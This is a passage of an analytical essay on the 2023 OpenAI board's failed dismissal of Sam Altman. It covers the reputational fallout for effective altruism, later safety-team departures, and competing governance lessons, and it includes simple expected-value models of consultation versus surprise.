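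The weekend is a good example of the tug-of-war that Bostrom and colleagues mention in passing. The directors fired Altman, Murati tried to rehire him, the directors replaced her, Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and the staff threatened to leave. OpenAI changed its chief executive three times in five days. Neither side had to be selfish, since each could believe that it was protecting the mission from the other.

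Fights like this can easily do more harm than winning is worth. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each side, that each move does 0.3 of damage to OpenAI whoever makes it, and that each move has a 50 percent chance of making the other side give in. Each move looks worthwhile on its own, because its expected gain of 0.5 is greater than the damage of 0.3. But one such fight in eight will last at least four moves, and by then OpenAI will have lost 1.2, more than either side could gain by winning.

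Bostrom and colleagues' usual remedy is for everyone to defer to a procedure both sides can accept. The independent investigation Shear had promised when he took the job was such a procedure. The staff could have waited for it with Altman still out, or the board could have offered it with Altman on leave. Neither side trusted the other to run the company in the meantime. They agreed to an investigation only as part of the deal that put Altman back in charge.

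## What the failure cost people concerned with AI safety

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats in the settlement, but critics blamed a much larger group, most of whom had known nothing about the plan. The wider version of the unilateralist's curse covers everyone worried about AI who can take a drastic step. It applies only if one member's failure harms the others, most obviously by damaging a reputation they share.

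### How a few people can spend a shared reputation

Researchers who study companies call this a reputation commons, because the firms in an industry share a reputation that any of them can damage. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons for it. Firms in an industry resemble one another, so people take what one does as typical. Outsiders often don't know enough to tell them apart. And people remember extreme events best, so a single disaster has too much influence on how they see the whole group. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, an index of the whole energy industry's reputation fell by 25 percent.

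Few newspaper readers in November 2023 could have explained the differences among people who worry about AI. Some are effective altruists, and some are rationalists, members of a loose community devoted to clear reasoning. Others are researchers who belong to neither group.

*Doing good together*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, considers whether the harm members do to each other's reputations gets worse as a movement grows. In a group of 100, each member accounts for 1 percent of what outsiders see, and a member's bad behavior affects the reputations of 100 people. In a group of 1,000, each member accounts for 0.1 percent but affects 1,000 people, so the two effects roughly cancel out. The exception is a story that spreads widely, because it can damage every member's reputation however large the group is. In 2017, 80,000 Hours warned that a major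 scandal was perhaps the most likely way for effective altruism to suffer a serious setback.

A company that cuts corners can ignore the harm to its rivals, but the agents in Bostrom and colleagues' model want what is best for everyone, so they should count such harm as part of an initiative's value. They will still act too often if they underestimate it. The OpenAI directors probably underestimated it, since they expected the staff to accept Altman's dismissal and had little reason to foresee a scandal.

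It is also unclear how much weight the directors were entitled to give to possible harm to the AI safety movement. Their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission, and a director who kept a dishonest chief executive to spare the movement embarrassment would have failed in that duty. But the mission was to make AI benefit humanity, so they could reasonably have considered whether a failure would make other people's safety work harder.

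Industries sometimes protect their reputations by policing themselves. Yue and Ingram describe the New York Clearing House Association, which helped preserve confidence during bank panics and whose member banks could inspect, punish and expel one another. Effective altruism has community managers who can keep people out of events, but nobody could stop the public from associating an OpenAI director with the movement.

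For risky actions, 80,000 Hours recommends following the median view among people who share your aims. The directors could not have learned that view without revealing their plan. Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argue in *Considering Considerateness* that people in a community of do-gooders should be considerably more considerate than ordinary morality requires, because inconsiderate behavior harms the whole community's reputation. The directors could have followed this advice more easily, starting by telling OpenAI's 770 employees why Altman was fired.

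### The backlash

Two of the directors had real ties to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, and McCauley was on the British board of Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for the movement's projects. D'Angelo's connection was much weaker. He had once worked at Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and was a director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Fortune (2023) said it was unclear whether Sutskever belonged to the movement, though it remarked on his "penchant for cult-like behavior".

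The criticism began while Altman was still out of his job:

- On 20 November 2023 Vinod Khosla, the investor who called on Shear to quit that day, published an opinion article. Khosla, in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and its misapplication.
- On 21 November the political scientist Henry Farrell compared OpenAI to a church. Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, wrote that the reporting seemed to show that God, not sex, lay behind Altman's downfall.
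- On 22 November came The Wall Street Journal's *Altman firing showed influence of effective altruism* (2023). According to its headline, Altman's return marked the limits of that influence.
- On 26 November the journalist Andrew Orlowski declared that the movement had "emerged the loser". Orlowski (2023), in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, called its beliefs mad and apocalyptic.

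Khosla was still as critical of the directors on 12 December, when he told Fortune (2023) that they were "misinformed" and had been "applying the wrong religion instead of making rational decisions". He thought China was a far greater danger than sentient AI. As an early investor in OpenAI, he had stood to lose a lot of money if the staff left.

Some critics got basic facts wrong. Orlowski wrote that OpenAI was founded on the principles of effective altruism, that its board consisted of enthusiasts for the movement, and that they could destroy the company if it strayed from those principles. OpenAI's founding documents commit it to benefiting humanity, a much broader aim, and only two of the four directors who fired Altman had clear ties to the movement.

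*Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* is a better example of how a shared reputation works. It acknowledges that "safetyists", "doomers" and effective altruists are not all the same people, and that the labels do not fit every director, but it still attributes detachment from reality, grandiosity and poor judgment to all of them.

None of the directors had claimed to be acting for effective altruism. But the movement's bad press was useful to Altman's allies, as Zvi points out, and the directors had said so little that critics could assign them a motive based on their résumés.

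### A reputation already damaged by FTX

Effective altruism's reputation had suffered before the firing. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous supporter. A jury convicted him of fraud about two weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Platformer wrote during the crisis that the movement's reputation had "cratered" the year before.

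OpenAI's executives were aware of this. The Wall Street Journal reported after the firing that the company's leaders and employees were increasingly worried that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists". Two days before Altman was fired, executives discussed the problem in a Slack channel that included Sutskever. One wrote that OpenAI needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the newspaper took to mean distancing the company further from the movement. Some of the worry was about Toner, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy and written an article praising Anthropic.

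At a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the crisis, the investor Peter Thiel also warned Altman about the movement's influence inside OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which draws on Hagey's reporting. Zvi calls Thiel's story paranoid and false, but thinks such fears contributed to Altman's campaign against Toner.

If so, the damage from FTX helped cause the firing. Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had weakened Toner's position at OpenAI, although she did not work with him. Altman's attempt to remove her then became one of the directors' grievances against him.

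Gwern argued that the Slack discussion turned Sutskever against Altman by showing him that the real objection to Toner was her ties to effective altruism. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it is unlikely because Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The discussion could at most have affected the timing of the firing.

The firing therefore added to an existing hostility, though it is hard to say how much. It could not turn away anyone who had already written off effective altruism in 2022. But a second public failure within about a year makes it harder to blame the first on one dishonest man. A Fortune article (2024) cited OpenAI as further evidence of a basic flaw in the movement, and claimed that the movement often loses out to market forces even among its own adherents.

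### What surveys can measure

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so the firing could not have changed their minds about it. In October 2023, a month before the firing, pollsters estimated that about 16 percent of American adults would claim to know the term. They lowered the estimate to about 3 percent after checking whether people could explain it, and to about 1 percent with stricter checks.

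Rethink Priorities, a research group that works closely with the effective altruism movement, surveyed 4,890 American adults between July and September 2024 and about 5,600 more between February and April 2025. From the second survey, it estimated that 12 percent of American adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism and that 1 to 2 percent really had. Eight percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Awareness of effective altruism had not reliably changed since 2024 and was no higher than before the firing.

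Among people who knew what effective altruism was, 65 to 70 percent viewed it favorably and 20 to 28 percent unfavorably. This group was only 1 to 2 percent of 5,600 respondents, or about 55 to 110 people, so the margin of error is roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. The first of the two surveys began eight months after the firing, so comparing them cannot show how opinion changed in November 2023.

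None of these surveys isolates the effect of the firing, but they contain some evidence about FTX. Rethink Priorities found that people who knew of both FTX and effective altruism rated the movement 4.4 on average, compared with 5.6 among those who knew only of the movement. FTX may have put them off, or people who follow financial scandals may have been more skeptical to begin with. Yet *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that only 13 of 233 people who had encountered the movement mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked about it. The firing, a boardroom dispute, probably came to mind no more often than a multibillion-dollar fraud did.

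Members of the movement were more likely to have followed the news. In a survey of 398 of them between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024, 304 gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the community. About 4 percent of these cited the OpenAI board as a very important reason, compared with 13 percent for FTX. The firing was only a few weeks old, so it was probably more on their minds than it would be later. Nearly a third of all respondents said they had stopped using the movement's name while still promoting its projects, but they were describing changes since FTX collapsed, and the survey cannot show how much OpenAI contributed.

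The public did not turn against caution about AI either. In a September 2023 poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (*Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*), 71 percent of voters said that AI's potential risks were greater than its potential benefits. In early 2024, according to the institute, 56 percent wanted AI progress stopped or significantly slowed, and 27 percent disagreed. The questions differed, so the figures don't show a trend, and the institute campaigns for regulation. Still, a collapse in public support for caution would probably have shown up in the second poll.

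If people concerned with AI safety lost credibility, they lost it mainly with a few thousand investors, executives, engineers and journalists. The loss would barely show up in a national survey, but these people decided whether someone with a background in effective altruism would get a job at an AI company or a seat on its board.

### What changed at OpenAI

Toner and McCauley lost their board seats as a result of the failed firing. Toner might have lost hers anyway, since Altman was already trying to remove her. But without the firing, McCauley might have stayed, and the board might have kept at least one director with a strong interest in safety and several years' knowledge of the company.

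It is less clear whether the firing caused Sutskever's departure. According to The New York Times, he had threatened to quit before the firing, after OpenAI promoted Pachocki. He had also concluded that Altman was a habitual liar, so he might well have left even if he had never voted to dismiss Altman. But his position was much worse after the vote, and the firing very likely made him leave sooner than he otherwise would have. He left in May 2024.

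Sutskever had been one of the leaders of the Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month, after its other leader, Jan Leike, also resigned. (The Mendocino Voice's account of Campbell's testimony puts this at the end of 2024, but the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute was already polling voters about it around the launch of the GPT-4o model in May.)

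OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, but about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never got close to that and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. They described the shortage as a lasting problem. If it began before November 2023, the firing did not cause the team's decline, though it probably hastened the team's end by driving out Sutskever.

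The case for blaming the failed firing is weakest for the AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked on the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the technology. OpenAI told her at the end of 2024, more than a year after the firing, that it was dissolving the team. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that the company had moved away from research and toward commercial products during her years there. That shift would have threatened her team even if nobody had tried to remove Altman.

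Zvi sees these departures as part of a purge. He says Altman's victory gave him control of the company, people who opposed him were "shown the door", and most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers left. "Purge" is too strong for at least some of these cases. OpenAI offered Campbell and her colleagues the chance to find other jobs in the company, and she left because she saw none that would let her continue her work. That differs from forcing out critics, though the effect on safety research may have been much the same. Zvi also acknowledges that OpenAI still had many excellent people working on safety in 2025 and had behaved more responsibly than several of its competitors.

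The largest change was the restructuring of October 2025, which left the charity with about a quarter of the business. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman defended the for-profit structure in court as the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI. OpenAI had already created its capped-profit company in 2019 because it needed money, and it would have needed money under any board.

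Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's lawyers to testify, argued that the charity gave up significant value in the 2025 deal without properly assessing what it received in return. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the charity's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission that the charity could not afford. Schizer replied that the charity could have had more.

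Schizer made the same criticism of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. Toner and McCauley were on the board at the time, so if he is right, their presence did not guarantee the charity a fair price. Still, they might have resisted the 2025 restructuring more than their successors did, especially after saying so much about the need for oversight. The firing removed these two likely objectors from the board and showed investors what a nonprofit board could do to them. It probably made the restructuring easier, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason for it.

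### What people concerned with safety gained

The firing also drew attention to who controls AI companies. In *New Poll*, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute's survey of 1,238 registered voters on 29 and 30 November 2023, 59 percent said the turmoil at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, while only 13 percent said it reduced the need. Many of the 59 percent presumably wanted regulation already, and a question about "leadership chaos" invites that answer.

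Some commentators blamed the people who brought Altman back. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people". It called the outcome a victory for "effective accelerationists", who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told The New Yorker that the board "was literally doing its job" and that Altman's return would discourage people from speaking out.

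A person familiar with the directors' thinking told the same magazine that Altman was now "on notice that people are watching". Reporters did keep investigating him, and some of what they published supported the board. But the claim was less true inside OpenAI, where Altman regained his board seat less than four months after the firing.

The directors got their best support at the 2026 trial, where Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Axios concluded that neither side had offered "a clean, reassuring story about AI governance". The testimony did not prove every charge against Altman, but it made it much harder to dismiss the directors as religious fanatics with no evidence. However, it came two and a half years after the firing, too late to protect anyone from the backlash.

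### How safety-minded commentators judged the directors

People who shared the directors' worries about AI disagreed about the firing. Within days, some effective altruists were calling it a disaster for the movement and asking Toner and McCauley to explain themselves or step down. One compared it to FTX, calling it another case of effective altruists acting irresponsibly with power over billions of dollars. Others replied that the board might have had good reasons and that it was far too early to judge. One suggested that a break with Silicon Valley could be good for the movement because it would push the movement toward the general public, which was more worried about AI than the technology industry was.

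Much of the criticism concerned the directors' silence. One commenter compared them to someone who shouts "fire", sets off the sprinklers and then refuses to say where the fire was. Such a person should not be surprised when others want to take away the button. The comparison fairly describes how the directors looked from outside, and it explains how people who wanted a safety-minded board to have power could be angry with this board for using it.

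Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given millions of dollars to groups working on AI risk, told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He was criticizing reliance on such schemes and did not say that the directors had been wrong about Altman, but some readers thought that one of effective altruism's largest donors was rejecting it.

Gwern has defended the directors by arguing that Altman had given them unusually good reasons to trust him. He had helped design a structure that let a nonprofit board dismiss him, which would have been strange if he had only wanted power. Gwern thinks Altman was sincere at first but came to believe, after OpenAI became successful, that the mission required him to be in control. The directors would then have been slow to notice the change, and slower still to tell one another. This explains well why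 they took so long to act, but less well why, after weeks of discussion, they had nothing ready to tell the staff.

Zvi had not changed his mind about the firing by 2025. He argued that critics focused too much on the directors' incompetence, since those directors were gone while Altman still ran the company. He also disputed Altman's reputation as a master of corporate politics. By Zvi's count, five of the nine directors in early 2023 were loyal to Altman, even without counting Sutskever, yet Altman let three allies leave without replacing them.

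Zvi thinks that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened, but there are other possibilities. The directors could have described events honestly and still mistaken some of Altman's carelessness for deceit, and WilmerHale found that they were free to dismiss him but not obliged to. Even so, few safety-minded writers who have studied the later evidence still think the directors had no case. The main complaint among these writers now is that the directors had a good case and lost anyway.

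## What different observers conclude from the episode

Observers disagree about why the directors lost, if they had a good case, so they also disagree about what a future board with similar doubts should do. Some want it to defer to more people. Others want it to explain itself better, hold more power, recruit more experienced directors, or move sooner.

All of this advice can be tested on one imaginary board. It has the same four directors and the same evidence as in November 2023, but outside lawyers have finished an investigation, and a written explanation is ready to publish with the announcement. The lawyers found roughly what WilmerHale found later, that the loss of trust was genuine and that the directors were free to dismiss Altman but not obliged to. For now, the example assumes that nobody warned him. Whether this preparation would be enough depends on why the real board failed.

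### Deferring to wider opinion

The unilateralist's curse suggests that people who favor a drastic step should give more weight to the views of those who don't. Among scholars, the Harvard lawyers Fried and Reiter come closest to applying this to OpenAI, although they write about accountability rather than how separate errors add up. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), they call the directors "self-appointed mission guardians", who could override investors and answered to nobody. Critics of such guardians usually expect them to do too little, because they will give in to people with money. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, since nobody can replace them or design a bonus that rewards them for benefiting humanity.

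Fried and Reiter cite Ben & Jerry's as a precedent. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors with the power to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt investors and also brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

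They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where investors nearly lost everything, Altman stayed, and Sutskever and Murati left to start competing companies. They doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors, whom investors can replace.

Ben & Jerry's is a good example of a board defeating its own purpose, but the board had worked with Unilever for about two decades without an open break, and two cases are very few. The OpenAI example is weaker. Murati did more than almost anyone to defeat the directors, so it is odd to count her departure against them, and Sutskever might have left anyway. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

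The best reply is that investors, Microsoft and employees with shares were the wrong people to defer to, because OpenAI's founders had set up the board to resist pressure from them. Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business, told Fortune during the crisis that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally" without conferring with investors.

Anthropic has tried a compromise. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have a duty to the company's mission and choose a majority of the directors, but a large enough majority of stockholders can dismiss the trustees. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and concede that it makes guardians more likely to do too little. It also makes them defer to investors, which is a poor substitute for deferring to people who want the common good but disagree with them.

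On this view, the prepared board would probably not have fired Altman. Its investigation would have included interviews with senior staff, and directors who were willing to defer would have held back because of how strongly the staff felt. If they had fired him anyway, they would have had better evidence, but the same four people would still have been accountable to no one.

### The right decision, badly carried out

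Zvi thinks the directors were right to fire Altman but handled it badly. He puts the most weight on the allegation that Altman misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner to another director. In his view, a board should dismiss anyone who lies to directors about one another to gain control of the board, almost regardless of what else is true. That rule is sensible, but it supports the firing only if Altman did lie.

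Zvi also offers much weaker support. He pasted Hagey's article into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, asked whether the firing was justified, and reported that Claude answered yes. One of his readers objected that such a question would nearly always get a yes.

After Sutskever's deposition became public, Zvi wrote in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* that if those involved had been open about their reasons from the start, and had otherwise executed well, "it would have worked" and Murati could have been chief executive. But he also calls Murati's refusal to support the directors fatal, and finishing an investigation would not have committed her to anything. To meet his conditions, she would have had to sign the written explanation.

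In the same post, Zvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, still calls him well "above replacement" for the job and says he would not swap him for a generic executive. Even a fully justified dismissal can leave a company worse off if the successor is worse. The only successor the directors had ready on the Friday was Murati, who says she wanted Altman to stay.

Not everyone agrees that Altman deserved to be fired. Zvi quotes Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who expects history to show that Altman was "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam works for Altman but is not simply a loyalist, since he had recently criticized some of OpenAI's legal tactics in public.

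Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Ten days after the firing, she argued in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (2023) that nonprofit directors have a special duty to see that their organization meets its mission, so they have cause to act if they believe the chief executive is failing it. She acknowledged that the public still didn't know how Altman had been less than straightforward. Her argument therefore supports the directors' right to act on their own judgment, but she had too little evidence to know whether that judgment was correct.

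Skeet was harder on Toner than Zvi is. She thought that publishing a paper about the company while on its board could violate the duty of loyalty, and that Toner should have resigned first. Resigning would have been tidier, but it would also have given Altman the result he wanted. If board members resign whenever they have something critical to publish, the board will soon have no critics.

Skeet also pointed out that directors must manage an organization's assets prudently, and that OpenAI could not pursue its mission if most of the staff quit. If she is right, "right decision, poor execution" is too generous to the directors, because deciding properly included working out whether the company would survive.

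Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons for the firing and changed sides anyway, which is still the strongest evidence against Zvi's prediction. An explanation on the first afternoon might have kept Sutskever on the board's side, since he switched only when the company seemed about to collapse, but it probably wouldn't have kept Murati.

### Power outside the boardroom

A third group of observers thinks that no explanation would have saved the directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes its title from a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for the way market pressure gradually makes companies give up their social aims. Hart and Zingales were thinking of shareholders in public companies. OpenAI had protected itself against shareholders, but it had promised a share of its future profits to its employees and to Microsoft,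 which supplied its computing power. The chapter calls such people and companies "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also halt the company.

There is good evidence of motive and opportunity for this. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $29 billion to about $80 billion in roughly a year. (The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300 percent, but it is about 176 percent.) After the firing, some outside investors considered valuing their stakes at zero. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. In November 2023, Microsoft could rely on the much less hostile move of offering jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

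The chapter acknowledges that its account of the weekend is partly speculation. Nobody has shown how many employees acted for money, and the Friday resignations suggest that some did not.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made the argument more bluntly in Fortune (2026) on the day Musk lost his case. He wrote that OpenAI's charter and its capital had conflicted, and "the capital won". Roberto Tallarita had drawn a similar lesson within weeks of the firing. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, he views conventional corporate governance as ill-equipped for AI.

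On this account, the prepared board would also have lost, though perhaps more slowly and on better terms, because a well-written document would not have changed what the shares were worth or who owned the servers. Later events give this some support. By the end of the *Musk v. Altman* trial, the public had most of what the prepared board could have published, some of it from Murati's sworn testimony, and Altman kept his job. But the trial was not a fair test of Zvi's prediction, because by 2026 the staff had long since taken Altman's side, many of his critics had left, and the company was worth far more. Zvi thinks Altman would now have to behave ten times worse to get into the same trouble.

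Fried and Reiter object that if the directors had so little power, it is hard to explain how they came close to wiping out OpenAI's investors. The directors had enough power to dismiss Altman and perhaps to destroy the company, but not enough to keep it running without him. That limit was not fixed, however. Microsoft's job offer threatened the company because nearly everyone seemed ready to take it, and a persuasive explanation for the firing might have convinced a few hundred employees to stay.

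A board that accepts this diagnosis should try to change who holds power before it needs to use its own. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers two ways of doing so:

- Tie employees' shares to safety, so that they receive fewer if the company has accidents or misses its safety goals. Somebody then has to measure safety, and a board that has itself drifted from the mission is a poor choice. The timing is also awkward, because shares that vest in three years do little to discourage a risk that may appear decades later.
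- Raise money through bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. Few investors want to buy bonds like that, and AI companies need enormous sums.

The chapter ends with advice that citizens who think AI is dangerous should not leave the problem to private arrangements. Gadinis wants courts to check that AI companies make safety decisions through a documented process, with named officials, expert advice and a board committee that monitors compliance. Courts already review whether a board took its job seriously when it sold the company or fired the chief executive. His proposal is practical, but it doesn't fit his own diagnosis well. If financial pressure could override a charter in five days, it could presumably override a process too, unless a court intervened within days.

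Neither proposal deals with Microsoft's job offers, which made the staff's threat to leave credible. The most direct remedy would have been a contract barring Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff in large numbers for some months after a change of chief executive, along with a second supplier of computing power. The best time to ask for such a contract was before Microsoft invested $10 billion in January 2023. Microsoft might well have refused, and agreements that restrict hiring can create legal problems.

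There is also a limit to what one powerful board can achieve. Fried and Reiter point out that if only one or two AI companies have guardians, their competitors will rush to take whatever profitable opportunities those guardians turn down.

### Inexperienced directors

In *Reflections*, Altman (2025) called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" and wrote that it had taught him the importance of a board with diverse viewpoints and broad experience. Sutskever, who saw the board firsthand as one of its directors, agrees that it was inexperienced.

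Others treat the firing as an ordinary case of bad management at the top. Evan Epstein, a corporate governance specialist in San Francisco, told Fortune (2023) that Silicon Valley tends not to focus on governance, and that "bad governance can destroy a company". Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, stress what the decision put at risk, including hundreds of skilled employees, billions of dollars and critical knowledge. They attribute the firing to the three independent directors and leave out Sutskever, the fourth director involved, who knew the company.

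Altman's essay is more generous to the directors than many of his allies were. He calls them well-meaning, which grants one of the conditions for the unilateralist's curse. He wishes he had done things differently but doesn't say which things, and he never mentions the charge that he was not candid. Treating the affair as a failure of governance avoids the question of whether he misled the board or the board wronged him.

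Altman, who had run Y Combinator before OpenAI, also showed inexperience. Skeet notes that Altman admitted he had not stayed close enough to his board to prevent the crisis. Inexperience explains well how the directors handled the last few weeks and the announcement, but not why they had stopped trusting Altman.

Experienced directors would have used the investigation to decide what to do, whereas the prepared board might have used it only to defend a decision it had already made. They would have shown Altman the findings, then perhaps negotiated his departure, with an agreed statement and a successor who wanted the job, or kept him on under written conditions. Either way, the public might never have heard of a crisis. This prediction is appealing because boards often part with chief executives this way, but it assumes that Altman would have negotiated quietly when he could have called his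 friends.

Altman's essay suggests that he had well-connected friends to call on. He thanks the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's Brian Chesky for working around the clock and using their "vast networks", and is reasonably confident that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them. Experienced directors might have had comparable networks or belonged to the same ones.

The main weakness of the advice to recruit experienced directors is that they usually get their experience at companies that exist to make money, and OpenAI's charity was supposed to be different. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, published while the outcome was still open, observed that the directors' actions were inexplicable if one saw OpenAI as a traditional startup. A board of seasoned executives might have avoided the crisis mainly because it would never have thought of dismissing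 such a successful chief executive.

### Waiting too long

The last explanation, that the directors acted a year or more too late, has fewer open advocates than the others. Gwern comes closest. He describes directors who were slow to notice that Altman had changed and even slower to tell one another. Some effective altruists criticize earlier decisions. They fault their movement for giving Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat before it had good reason to trust him, and then for rarely criticizing OpenAI, even in private.

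The timing supports this view, since the ChatGPT launch, the false report about the GPT-4 enhancements and Murati's written complaints all date from the autumn and winter of 2022. Delay gave more people a reason to defend Altman, because in the following twelve months Microsoft invested its $10 billion, ChatGPT made him famous, and the staff's shares nearly tripled in value.

If so, a board that had prepared the right documents would have done better than the real one but probably still would have lost, for the reasons *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives. The same documents might have been enough a year earlier, when Microsoft had less at stake and most employees had less to lose.

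The directors did not have the votes to fire Altman a year earlier, when, by Zvi's count, his allies still held a majority. They also lacked the documents, because Murati and Sutskever did not tell the board most of what they knew until autumn 2023. Directors who had tried to dismiss Altman over a product launch in December 2022 would deservedly have lost.

The advice makes more sense if it means pressing doubts sooner. After the ChatGPT launch, the board could have adopted a written rule requiring the chief executive to report product releases, safety approvals and outside interests to the directors by a fixed deadline. Directors friendly to Altman could have voted for it without being disloyal, and he could hardly have objected in public. Any later failure to report would have broken a rule, and any false report would have been in writing. Instead, the directors had to compare memories.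 Toner says they tried to improve the board's structures and processes, but she has not described a rule like this one.

### Where the advice conflicts

Most boards could not follow all of this advice at once, because each part of it has a price.

| Advice to the next board | What the board gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Consult more people | A better idea of how others will react | More people who can warn the chief executive |
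| Investigate first and publish the reasons | Firmer evidence, and a case that staff can judge | Time, legal risk, and exposure of its sources |
| Bargain for structural power | A decision that it can enforce | Years of work, and money from investors who refuse the terms |
| Recruit experienced directors | Better procedure, and useful contacts | Possibly the willingness to put the mission first |
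| Press doubts sooner | Lower stakes, and a written record | Early conflict over thin evidence |

The sharpest conflict is between consulting widely and keeping dismissal possible. The prepared board described so far completed its investigation without a leak. Suppose instead that each person the lawyers interview has an independent 10 percent chance of warning Altman, that a warning ends the plan, and that a surprise dismissal like the real one has a 20 percent chance of lasting. The investigation then improves the directors' chances of removing him only if it makes the staff likely enough to accept the result to outweigh the risk of a leak.

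| People interviewed | Chance that nobody warns Altman | Chance of acceptance needed to beat a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 27% |
| 6 | 53% | 38% |
| 12 | 28% | 71% |
| 24 | 8% | Impossible |

Someone who shares Zvi's optimism might give a prepared board an 80 percent chance of winning over the staff. After six interviews, the board would then have a 43 percent chance of removing Altman, about twice its chance with a surprise firing. Someone who thinks equity and computing power decide such disputes might put the chance of staff acceptance at 30 percent, in which case even six interviews would make removing him less likely. Neither observer can defend a secret inquiry with dozens of interviews, like WilmerHale's.

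But this comparison wrongly treats all failures as equal. OpenAI still exists if Altman hears of the plan and stops it, but it may not if the directors fire him and the staff revolt. If a dismissal is again worth +1 with the staff's acceptance and −2 without it, and a leaked plan is worth zero, a surprise dismissal with a 20 percent chance of acceptance is worth −1.4. An inquiry with 24 interviews almost certainly leaks, so it is worth about zero, much more than the surprise dismissal.

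Surprise is the better choice only if a leak is worth less than about −1.6, which is nearly as bad as a staff revolt. A director could believe this, because Altman would know who had moved against him, would probably try to replace them, and might then run the most important AI company in the world with no check on him. The disagreement is therefore about how much worse things would be with Altman forewarned and still in charge. Directors who think they would be much worse will consult few people, while those who mainly fear destroying the company should consult widely and accept that they may lose the chance to act.

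A board can also avoid some of this conflict by starting early. If it sets reporting rules, arranges contracts with suppliers and recruits new directors before it has any plan to dismiss the chief executive, those steps can't reveal one. OpenAI's directors had to choose between secrecy and consultation in the autumn of 2023 partly because they had little else to rely on.
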